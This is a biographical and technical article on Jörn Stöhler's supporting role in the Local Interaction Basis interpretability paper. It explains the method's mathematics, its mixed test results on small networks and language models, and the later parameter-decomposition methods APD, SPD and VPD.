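# Jörn Stöhler: career, interpretability research and views on AI alignment

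## Who Jörn Stöhler is and what the public record shows

Jörn Stöhler, who appears on internet forums as Joern Stoehler, is known for one piece of published research, a method for finding meaningful structure inside neural networks. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues proposed rewriting the numbers inside a network so that each one stands for something the network uses in its computation. The method did fairly well on two small test networks but did not make language models easier to understand. Stöhler played a supporting role, contributing early code that the team later replaced and some help with early analysis. Stöhler has also commented on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

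### The career in order of date

The earliest trace of Stöhler is probably from 2022. Stöhler mentions in forum comments having taken part in a group forecasting exercise, probably the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, dates the tournament to June through October of that year.

Many people who do alignment research outside an institution live on grants. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants made between January 2022 and April 2023 by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for much of this work. It does not name Stöhler as a recipient. This is only weak evidence that he received no grant from the fund in that period, because the published table lists many recipients as "Anonymous" and 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their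 grants.

Several of Stöhler's later co-authors do appear there. Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin, with Callum McDougall, received $125,000 in May 2022 to study why neural networks develop modules, parts that work largely on their own. Magdalena Wache received $62,040 that October for nine months of part-time research. In January 2023 Bushnaq received another $72,560 as a six-month stipend for two people to work on a formal definition of modularity. The entry does not name the second person, and nothing connects it with Stöhler. LIB also searches networks for modules, so these grants probably paid for some of its groundwork, though the fund's report does not mention the method.

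Stöhler joined the LIB project before May 2024. Bushnaq and colleagues credit Stöhler with work on "much earlier versions" of the code, which suggests the work began well before publication, but they give no dates.

The firmest date is 20 May 2024, when the team announced its results on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research with close ties to LessWrong. The post, Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), covers two papers, only one of which Stöhler co-wrote. The other, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Bushnaq, Mendel and six colleagues, is theoretical and sets out the ideas that LIB grew from. When Apollo Research put the same summary on its own website on 30 May, it added that a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted the theoretical paper as a "Spotlight".

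LessWrong's *Apollo Research (org)* page, which collects posts about the organisation, lists the account "Joern Stoehler" as a co-author of the announcement. This ties the account's comments to the paper's co-author by more than a shared name.

The confirmed record ends in May 2024. Stöhler's Alignment Forum profile contains only that post and no biography, and neither the paper nor Stoehler's LessWrong comments mention a degree, a training programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp, an employer or a current role.

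*Protocol — Meeting on 2025-11-04* (2025), a project page by a Jörn Stöhler, records a meeting with Kai Cieliebak and Elisabeth Gaar about an unfinished MSc thesis on computing systolic ratios for four-dimensional convex polytopes. A systolic ratio compares the shortest closed orbit on a shape's boundary with the shape's volume. The page does not show that the thesis was later completed. It also does not connect its author with LIB, so it is unconfirmed whether this is the same Jörn Stöhler.

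### An independent researcher on an Apollo project

The LIB paper's footnotes mark Stöhler, Griffin and Wache as "Independent" and place Kaarel Hänni at Cadenza Labs. Stöhler could easily be mistaken for an Apollo researcher, because the single line beneath the paper's ten names reads "Apollo Research".

Apollo's own description agrees with the footnotes. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis*, the LessWrong copy of the announcement, describes the work as produced at Apollo "in collaboration with" Hänni, Griffin, Stöhler, Wache and Cindy Wu, who worked on the theoretical paper. LessWrong also lists eleven authors for Apollo's update on its first year, including all six LIB authors without an outside affiliation and none of the other four. Being listed as an author doesn't prove employment, but the division is the same in each source.

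"Independent" means that Stöhler named no institution for the paper. The work could have been unpaid, funded by a grant, or done under contract with Apollo itself.

Even a correct affiliation from 2024 is also little evidence of later employment, because papers tend to list where people did the work. Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, had left for Goodfire, another organisation that does interpretability research, by June 2025, according to Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Yet *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review published that September, still lists Sharkey under Apollo.

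Apollo Research was young when the LIB paper appeared. It dates from 2023, the year its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, finished a doctorate in machine learning, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. During the doctorate he had also done independent safety research on a nine-month stipend from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The fund's account of the stipend, *Marius Hobbhahn*, describes Apollo as a nonprofit working on model evaluations and interpretability, and mentions a partnership with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Apollo was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, so it operated under that organisation's charitable status.

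Model evaluations test what a trained AI system can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it will deceive its users. A system might behave well in a test for a bad reason, and its behaviour alone may not show that. LIB belonged to interpretability research, which tries to look at the reasons directly.

### What the research is about

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, applies a simple function and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the input. In GPT2-small, the larger of the two language models the team tried LIB on, the main list passed between layers has 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. The model has 12 layers and about 85 million weights.

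All of a neural network's internal numbers can be inspected, but nobody wrote them and they have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these numbers what computation the network performs, much like recovering a program's design from its machine code.

A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. Some neurons roughly track one thing, such as French text or computer code. Many respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity, and Bushnaq and colleagues reject the neuron as the unit of analysis for this reason.

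Their alternative is the feature, a property of the input or the computation that a network represents, here as a direction in the space of activations. Each direction corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and that French text produces the activations (1, 1) while code produces (1, −1). The first neuron's activation is 1 in both cases, so on its own it doesn't distinguish French from code. But the sum of the two activations is 2 for French and 0 for code, and the first minus the second is 0 for French and 2 for code. The sum and the difference are clean features because each responds to only one of the two, while the first neuron responds to both.

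A basis is a set of directions in which one can write a layer's activations. The individual neurons form one basis, and their sum and difference form another that carries the same information. If all of a network's features are like those in this example, the interpreter's job is to find the right basis, which has no more directions than the layer has neurons.

There is a less convenient possibility. A network may store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Take two neurons again, but with three features, whose directions point away from each other at equal angles of 120 degrees:

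$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A feature is read by multiplying the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings are negative, so setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, gives the right answer. If the first and second features are active together, the activations are (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The positive readings still show which features are present, but at half their true strength. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel, so the activations are (0, 0) and all three readings are 0.

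Superposition therefore works if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most of the things a text could be about are absent from any one sentence. Superposition makes interpretation harder, because no choice of two axes will separate three features. The interpreter has to find an "overcomplete" set of directions, one with more directions than there are neurons, and there are many more such sets to search through.

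When the LIB team began, it was unclear which of these pictures fitted real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that methods built on superposition had already produced interpretable results, and that superposition might occur in only some parts of a layer. They still assumed an ordinary basis was enough when they built LIB, because this made the theory simpler. According to Apollo Research's summary, *The Local Interaction Basis*, the team also wanted a bet that did not depend on the same assumptions as other research in the field. If superposition turned out to be rare, LIB might find features that other methods had described in needlessly complicated ways. Even the best ordinary basis would leave features mixed together if superposition was common.

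## The Local Interaction Basis: how it works and what Stöhler contributed

A layer has infinitely many ordinary bases, so the LIB team needed a rule for choosing one. They took it from the companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Stöhler did not co-author. That paper starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Some of what an interpreter sees in the weights therefore depends only on which of these settings training happened to reach. A description that is the same for all equivalent settings would leave out these details, and so should be simpler.

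### Degeneracy and the loss landscape

Degeneracy is the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes. For example, some neurons use a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Doubling every weight into such a neuron doubles its activation, and halving every weight out of it cancels the doubling, so the network's output stays the same. The absolute size of a weight is therefore not always meaningful on its own, as *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out.

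Networks without such a function between layers have even more freedom. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives the example of inserting any invertible matrix $O$ between two layers, with its inverse beside it:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 O)(O^{-1} W_1)$$

The activations between the two layers can change completely while the output does not change at all.

These freedoms follow from the architecture, and researchers can correct for them. In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the additional freedom that a network acquires in training. To count it, they used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

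The theory deals with the loss, a number that measures how badly a network does its task. The loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of the network's parameters. It is like terrain with a horizontal dimension for each parameter and the loss as the height, and training moves downhill. If changing some parameters near the bottom of a valley doesn't affect the loss, the valley floor is flat in those directions.

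The local learning coefficient measures this flatness. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum $\theta^*$ where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. Then

$$\lambda(\theta^*) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\ \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

If the volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, this formula gives the exponent. A small coefficient means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost equally well.

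In the simplest case, a network has $N$ parameters, of which $N_{\text{free}}$ have no effect on the loss, and each of the others raises the loss with the square of its distance from the minimum. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, each parameter that matters must stay within a distance proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The volume is then proportional to $\epsilon^{(N-N_{\text{free}})/2}$, which gives

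$$\lambda = \tfrac12\,(N - N_{\text{free}})$$

Twice the coefficient is thus the number of parameters that matter. For example, a network with three parameters and the loss $w_1^2$ has a coefficient of ½ because only one parameter matters. If all $N$ parameters matter, the coefficient is $N/2$, the value that *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives for ordinary ("regular") statistical models. The same counting works in some small neural networks. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5 between two solutions because three more parameters matter in the second.

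Counting flat directions can also be misleading. With the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$, either parameter can change freely while the other stays at zero, but moving both away from zero raises the loss. The settings with zero loss therefore form a cross, and the coefficient gives one degree of freedom, although there seem to be two.

Singular learning theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low coefficient and that such solutions generalise better to new data. Trained networks should therefore contain a good deal of degeneracy. But the prediction applies directly only at the lowest point of the whole landscape and in the limit of infinite data, and two networks can have equal loss while making different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore proposed a "behavioural loss", which measures how far a network's outputs move from those of the original:

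$$L_B(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{x} \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2$$

They also stopped taking $\epsilon$ to zero, so that two networks differing only by a little noise count as the same. They define the effective parameter count as twice the resulting coefficient. They left open how to choose $\epsilon$.

Researchers still use the coefficient. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how estimates of it jump at particular moments in training, as new internal structure forms. LIB does not compute the coefficient. The team used the theory only as a guide to which parts of a network's description they could remove.

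### Where the freedom comes from

A short calculation shows where to look. Let $f_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from it to neuron $i$ in the next layer, and let $p_i$ be the weighted sum that neuron $i$ receives. By the chain rule, a small change in the weight affects output $k$ by

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial\,\text{output}_k}{\partial p_i}\; f_j$$

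One factor is the activation the weight multiplies, and the other is how sensitive the output is to the neuron the weight feeds into. Redundancy in either can create free parameters.

Suppose two neurons always have equal activations $f_1$ and $f_2$. If a neuron in the next layer computes $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, its output depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it. This frees one parameter for each neuron in the next layer. The team later tested an image network with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, where one such redundancy in the first hidden layer would free 60 parameters.

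Redundancy in the sensitivities works similarly. If later layers respond only to the sum of two neurons' inputs, raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. The saving is less certain here, because a loss that is flat for very small changes can still rise for larger ones.

The companion paper also describes a form of degeneracy that LIB does not remove. If two ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs, their incoming weights can be mixed, within limits, and the mixing undone in their outgoing weights. For LIB, the team assumed that most of the degeneracy comes from redundant activations and gradients, but they did not show this for language models.

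### Building the basis

The team first writes the network as a chain in which each layer depends only on the one before it. They also treat biases, the constants that a layer adds, as weights on an extra activation fixed at 1. They then change the basis of each layer in two stages.

The first stage is principal component analysis (PCA). Each input to the network gives one point in a layer's activation space, and a whole dataset gives a cloud of points. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to that, and so on. Bushnaq and colleagues apply it as follows:

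1. They centre the cloud by subtracting the average activations.
2. They rotate the axes to line up with the principal components.
3. They drop directions along which the activations hardly vary.
4. They rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1.

The rescaling, called whitening, makes the cloud equally wide in every direction, so the axes can rotate again without becoming correlated. The rotation in the second stage can therefore depend on influence alone.

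The second stage starts at the last layer and works backwards. In the last layer the team only centres and rotates the activations. For each earlier layer they compute a Jacobian, the table of how much each feature in the next layer changes when each direction in the current layer changes slightly. Writing $\tilde f^{\,l}$ for the whitened activations of layer $l$ and $\hat f^{\,l+1}$ for the finished features of the next layer, its entries are

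$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f_i^{\,l+1}}{\partial \tilde f_j^{\,l}}$$

The features of the next layer have to be ready first, which is why the method runs backwards.

The Jacobian usually varies with the input $x$, so the team stacks the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and finds its right singular vectors. The first is the direction in which a small step has the largest mean squared effect on the next layer across the dataset. The second has the largest effect among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each vector's singular value gives the size of its effect.

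The team rotates the activations to line up with these vectors and drops directions whose singular values are close to zero. They multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that a feature's scale reflects its importance to the next layer. With $\bar f$ for the average activations, $U$ and $V$ for the two rotations, $D$ for the variances and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ for the singular values, the whole change of basis is

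$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, D^{-1/2}\, U\,(f - \bar f)$$

LIB drops directions that have no effect on anything later in the network, even if activations vary a lot along them. Such a direction might hold information the network has finished using. PCA on its own would keep it, because PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them.

How well the theory supports the method depends on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that if every layer is linear, each feature in the new basis interacts with at most one feature in the next layer, which is as sparse as a useful graph can be. They also wanted a basis that doesn't depend on arbitrary parameter choices, and they show that the basis LIB is modelled on comes close to this. If a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights are adjusted to undo the change, the features stay the same, apart from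 changes of sign and some special cases.

Real networks are nonlinear. For a single input, the singular vectors still give the sparsest interactions, but for a whole dataset the team calls its choice a "guess" and has no proof that it is the best. The derivation also assumes that activations and gradients are independent of each other and that different layers are roughly independent. The companion paper describes these as "strong assumptions". Under them, LIB is a reasonable method to try, but only experiments could show whether it finds meaningful features in a trained model.

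### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real network. Suppose a layer has three whitened directions, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and the final layer has two features:

$$g_1 = \frac{3\,(f_1+f_2)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{0.1\,(f_1-f_2)}{\sqrt2}$$

There are four interactions, since $f_1$ and $f_2$ each affect both $g_1$ and $g_2$. The third direction affects neither. The layer is linear, so the Jacobian is the same for every input:

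$$J = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 0\\ 0.1 & -0.1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its right singular vectors are $u_1 = (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, $u_2 = (f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_3 = f_3$, with singular values 3, 0.1 and 0. LIB drops $f_3$ and rescales the other two, which gives the features $\hat f_1 = 3u_1$ and $\hat f_2 = 0.1u_2$. Then $g_1 = \hat f_1$ and $g_2 = \hat f_2$, so there are two interactions instead of four.

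PCA could not have found this basis. All three directions have a variance of 1 after whitening, so the activations alone give no reason to prefer $u_1$ to $f_1$, and they don't show that $f_3$ is useless. If $f_3$ had varied most before whitening, PCA would even have ranked it first.

### From a basis to a graph of modules

The new basis supplies the nodes of the interaction graph. For the edges, the team needed a measure of how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. They chose integrated gradients. For input $x$, the share of feature $i$ in layer $l+1$ that comes from feature $j$ in layer $l$ is

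$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right]_{z=\alpha f(x)} d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the function that computes the next layer. The integral averages the slope of $F_i$ along a straight line from zero to the actual activations. Suppose, for illustration, that $F(z) = z^2$ and the activation is 3. The slope at the end of the line is 6, and multiplying it by the activation gives 18, twice the true output of 9. The average slope along the line is 3, which gives exactly 9.

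The property that the shares add up to the output is called completeness. Bushnaq and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it is the only method that has completeness and four other properties they wanted, including consistent behaviour when the basis changes. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four different sets of axioms and show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies any of them. These results are only as persuasive as the axioms, so someone who doesn't think the shares need to add up has less reason to prefer the method.

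To get one number per edge, the team takes the root mean square over the dataset:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D} A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

A plain average would let positive and negative effects cancel. In the worked example, the two remaining edges have strengths of 3 and 0.1.

These calculations take a lot of computation in transformers, the networks behind language models, because activations at one position in a text can affect those at later positions. The team combined the later positions with random plus and minus signs and took the gradient of the combination, which avoided computing every pair of positions. Even with this shortcut, the second stage for GPT2-small took about 24 hours of computing time on an A100, a data-centre chip, and used only 500 of the 50,000 text sequences used for the PCA.

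The team then prunes the graph by ablation. To remove one edge, they compute the receiving feature as if the sending feature were zero, while all other features in the next layer still receive its true value. They search for the largest number of edges they can remove, starting with the weakest, while keeping performance above a chosen level. For the modular-addition model, which adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113, this level was 99.9% accuracy. This count of removable edges is reliable only if an edge's strength is a good guide to its importance. The team acknowledges that removing edges can also push a network into states that never occur in normal use.

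This test also helped the team choose between LIB and the companion paper's original Interaction Basis. The original measures a direction's influence on the final layer, whereas LIB measures its influence on the next layer. On one modular-addition model, the original needed 131 and 82 edges in the two parts of the network, and LIB needed 133 and 82. Since the results were nearly the same, the team used LIB because it took less computation.

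The last step divides the graph into modules, groups of features that interact much more with one another than with the rest. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, searches for a division in which the connections inside groups are stronger than chance would predict. The team gives it the logarithm of each edge's strength, relative to the weakest edge the network needs:

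$$\mathcal E_{ij} = \log\left(\frac{E_{ij}}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the strength of that weakest edge. The logarithm comes from the companion paper's argument about modularity. If two modules do not interact, changing parameters in one cannot reduce the freedom in the other, so their degeneracies add. Each connection between them reduces that freedom by an amount that grows roughly with the logarithm of the connection's strength. If learning favours degeneracy, it should also favour modular networks. Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a heuristic and acknowledge that real tasks may have no good modular solutions.

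### Who did what

The LIB paper ends with a statement of each person's contribution. Lucius Bushnaq led the theory and had worked on the framework and the method "before anyone else joined the project". Jake Mendel tested and developed the method with theoretical arguments and experimental counterexamples. Kaarel Hänni first proposed using integrated gradients and helped refine the theory.

Dan Braun led development of the final codebase, with significant contributions from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Stefan Heimersheim. This code replaced "much earlier versions" by Stöhler, Avery Griffin and Marius Hobbhahn. Braun and Goldowsky-Dill extended the code to language models, and Goldowsky-Dill also wrote the edge-ablation experiments.

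Hobbhahn did much of the analysis of earlier versions of LIB, with support from Griffin and Stöhler. This analysis covered a modular-addition transformer, a network trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and GPT2-small. Heimersheim and Goldowsky-Dill ran the main published experiments. Heimersheim led the analysis of modular addition, Goldowsky-Dill led the analysis of the MNIST network, and they shared the work on language models equally.

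Heimersheim was also the paper's main writer. According to FAR.AI's profile of him, he holds a doctorate in astronomy and has since moved to Google DeepMind. Bushnaq coordinated the team, and Hobbhahn managed it and advised throughout.

The contribution statement does not credit Stöhler with any part in the theory, the final code, the published analysis or the writing. The published results leave out the MNIST network and use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for the image test. The published results for modular addition and GPT2-small come from the later analysis. Probably none of the paper's numbers came from Stöhler's code.

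Even so, the early code may well have helped the team to find problems in its formulas. The method changed considerably during the project, and the final code repository, *rib (LIB)*, still contains older formulas for the basis. Its documentation warns of known counterexamples to one of them and calls another "technically wrong". But neither the paper nor the documentation explains which formulas Stöhler's version used or what the team learned from it, and the statement does not specify what each of the three writers contributed to the early code.

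The statement is also incomplete. It has no entry for Magdalena Wache, one of the paper's ten authors, so it may leave out some of Stöhler's contributions too.

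## What the tests of the method found and what followed

In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues published tests of LIB on two kinds of small network they had trained themselves and on two existing language models. They compared it with PCA alone, which is a weak test because they had designed LIB to improve on PCA. LIB did clearly better on image networks, somewhat better on modular addition and barely better on language models.

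### Modular addition

The modular-addition network is a one-layer transformer. The team trained five copies from different random starting points, or seeds, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. All five got every remaining pair right.

The task is a good test because researchers already know roughly how such networks solve it. The network turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles. Because angles repeat after a full turn, their sum gives the remainder. The network usually does this at several frequencies and combines the results to make the answer more reliable. A clean feature should therefore follow a single frequency.

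The team first looked for useless features, meaning those that received input but had no visible effect on anything later. They inspected the first 25 features in each of five networks, at the point between the two main parts of a transformer layer: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Counting by eye, they found about 14 useless features in total under PCA (the features they list come to 15) and 3 under LIB. They expected some false positives, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. PCA also kept many useless features in the last layer, while LIB did not. This advantage of LIB matters less, because running PCA one step later would also remove them.

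LIB's features were not consistently cleaner than PCA's. The team took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those in which one frequency explained more than 90% of the variance. In one network, LIB had 13 such features and PCA had 5. In the other four networks combined, LIB had 61 and PCA had 63.

The results for interactions were also mixed. To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA across attention in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. After the team adjusted a setting, the search for modules separated the frequencies fairly well in the network they picked as their simplest example. It did less well in the others, and the team concluded that it was unreliable.

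### Animals and vehicles

The team trained five image networks to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They were right 46.6 to 48.4% of the time, only a little better than the 41% of a simple linear classifier. Basic convolutional networks, which are built for images, can reach 87%. The team expected its networks to rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

LIB had its clearest success here, with sparser interactions than PCA in every layer and every seed. About 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

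LIB also found one direction in each layer that captures most of the distinction between animals and vehicles. The team measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932 on its own, compared with 0.946 for the output of the whole network. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

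Whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle explains only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest could be noise, or the direction could have a second function. The team checked their interpretation by replacing each picture's value with the average for its true group, which raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%.

However, this intervention gives the network the picture's correct group, animal or vehicle, which rules out about half the classes. The improvement is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. It is weaker evidence that the remaining variance was noise, because the benefit of the correct label could hide some harm from overwriting other information.

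### Language models

The language models were GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters that writes very simple stories. In these models, the team removed as many interactions as it could without raising the loss by more than 0.1, which in GPT2-small was 80 to 95% of them under either basis. LIB did slightly better in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy.

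These percentages make the graph sound sparser than it is. Two layers of 768 features have 589,824 possible interactions between them, so 5% is still about 29,000. The team also acknowledged that a 0.1 rise in loss is fairly large and that they had chosen this figure arbitrarily.

On TinyStories-1M, LIB gave sparser interactions than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. LIB may work better on smaller models, or the extra data may have helped, since the team used 50,000 text sequences for the second stage of the method, compared with 500 for GPT2-small. They did not repeat the GPT2-small test with more data. They argued that even if the share of removable interactions rose from about 80% to 90%, the graph would still be too dense for the work they had in mind.

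The features were mostly hard to interpret. Position in the text explains about 97% of the variance in the first four directions in GPT2-small. One direction marks the first position, one rises steadily along the text, and two rise and fall like waves. PCA gave much the same result.

Features related to meaning were less clear. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but also to other things. Another responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples could easily have given it a misleading label. The team found no evidence of modules in the language models either.

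Bushnaq and colleagues also mentioned a stronger competitor, the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a set that can be much larger than the number of neurons. They found its features easier to understand than LIB's, but described this as a subjective impression and did not measure it.

### Was the basis too small?

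The team speculated that language models have more features than dimensions, which is known as superposition, and that an ordinary basis was therefore the wrong assumption. Superposition would also explain why sparse autoencoders did better.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. The second stage of LIB used little data on GPT2-small, and the rule for choosing directions across a whole dataset was a guess. Either could have contributed to the failure.

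A good test would change only the number of directions allowed. The team said it wanted to develop a version of LIB for bases with more directions than dimensions. If that version found clearer features and sparser interactions in GPT2-small from the same data, the diagnosis would be much stronger. Researchers could also train small networks whose features they know in advance, with and without superposition, and see whether LIB fails only on those with superposition. The LIB paper reports neither experiment.

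### Splitting the weights instead

Four of LIB's authors, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, next tried a different approach with Lee Sharkey. Their January 2025 paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Stöhler is neither an author of the paper nor mentioned in its acknowledgements.

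APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps in weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would hold that fact, and removing that component should matter only when the network needs the fact.

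The idea owes a good deal to the work on degeneracy behind LIB, but APD looks for changes to the weights that make no difference on some inputs, not on all of them. It trains the components towards three goals:

1. The components should add up to the original weights.
2. Only a few should be necessary for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and adjusts them until the output matches the original.
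3. Each component should be simple, which here means that its weight matrices have low rank. They should read from and write to few independent directions.

This avoids LIB's limit on the number of features. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, the weights that write the features into the neurons form a matrix with two rows and three columns, which splits into three parts:

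$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac12\\0&0&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

Each part handles one feature, although there are only two neurons.

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. In two networks, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and one with 40 features in 10, APD found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small in the first network and 6% too small in the second. Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of another function. Results were less clean when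 the neurons were spread over two layers.

APD was not practical for larger networks. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer.

### From toy networks to language models

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) removed much of this cost. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, which take far less memory. They also trained a function to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the predicted importance is $g$, SPD multiplies the piece by

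$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full, while SPD may remove any amount of a piece with importance 0. The output should stay the same whichever random numbers come up.

SPD recovered the expected pieces in all the toy networks, with almost no shrinkage. It also corrected an earlier APD result for the network that computes 100 functions. APD had split the final weight matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, but SPD showed that the matrix works as a single unit of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed APD's error to a badly chosen setting. A tidy decomposition can therefore be wrong even in a toy network, and the risk is greater in a language model because nobody knows the right answer.

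Bushnaq also worked on a related method, local loss landscape decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this method also looks for directions among the weights, but by reconstructing gradients instead of the weights.

In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reported the first decomposition of a whole language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. It used a version of the method called VPD. VPD removes unimportant pieces at random, but it also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 active at each position in a text.

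Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to words that mark a position in time. Some attention behaviour that had seemed to belong to a single part of a layer turned out to be spread over several. Editing one piece by hand let the team change which emoticons the model predicted.

It is less clear how much of the model the decomposition explains. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the pieces that VPD judged important, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. Searches also still found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal damaged the model. Removing the combinations found after 20 search steps changed its predictions moderately, but removing those found after 320 steps changed them drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition has to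 withstand every possible attack, but they have not settled how much resistance is enough.

They also compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a layer does to its input. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD lost less performance for a given number of active parts. It had no general advantage when the methods were trained on the same objective, though it did better on objectives it had not been trained on. In a test where a language model picked the odd one out among several texts, VPD's pieces were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders. VPD's clearest advantage was the stability of its pieces, since it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 when allowed eight times as many, whereas transcoders kept dividing their features into narrower ones.

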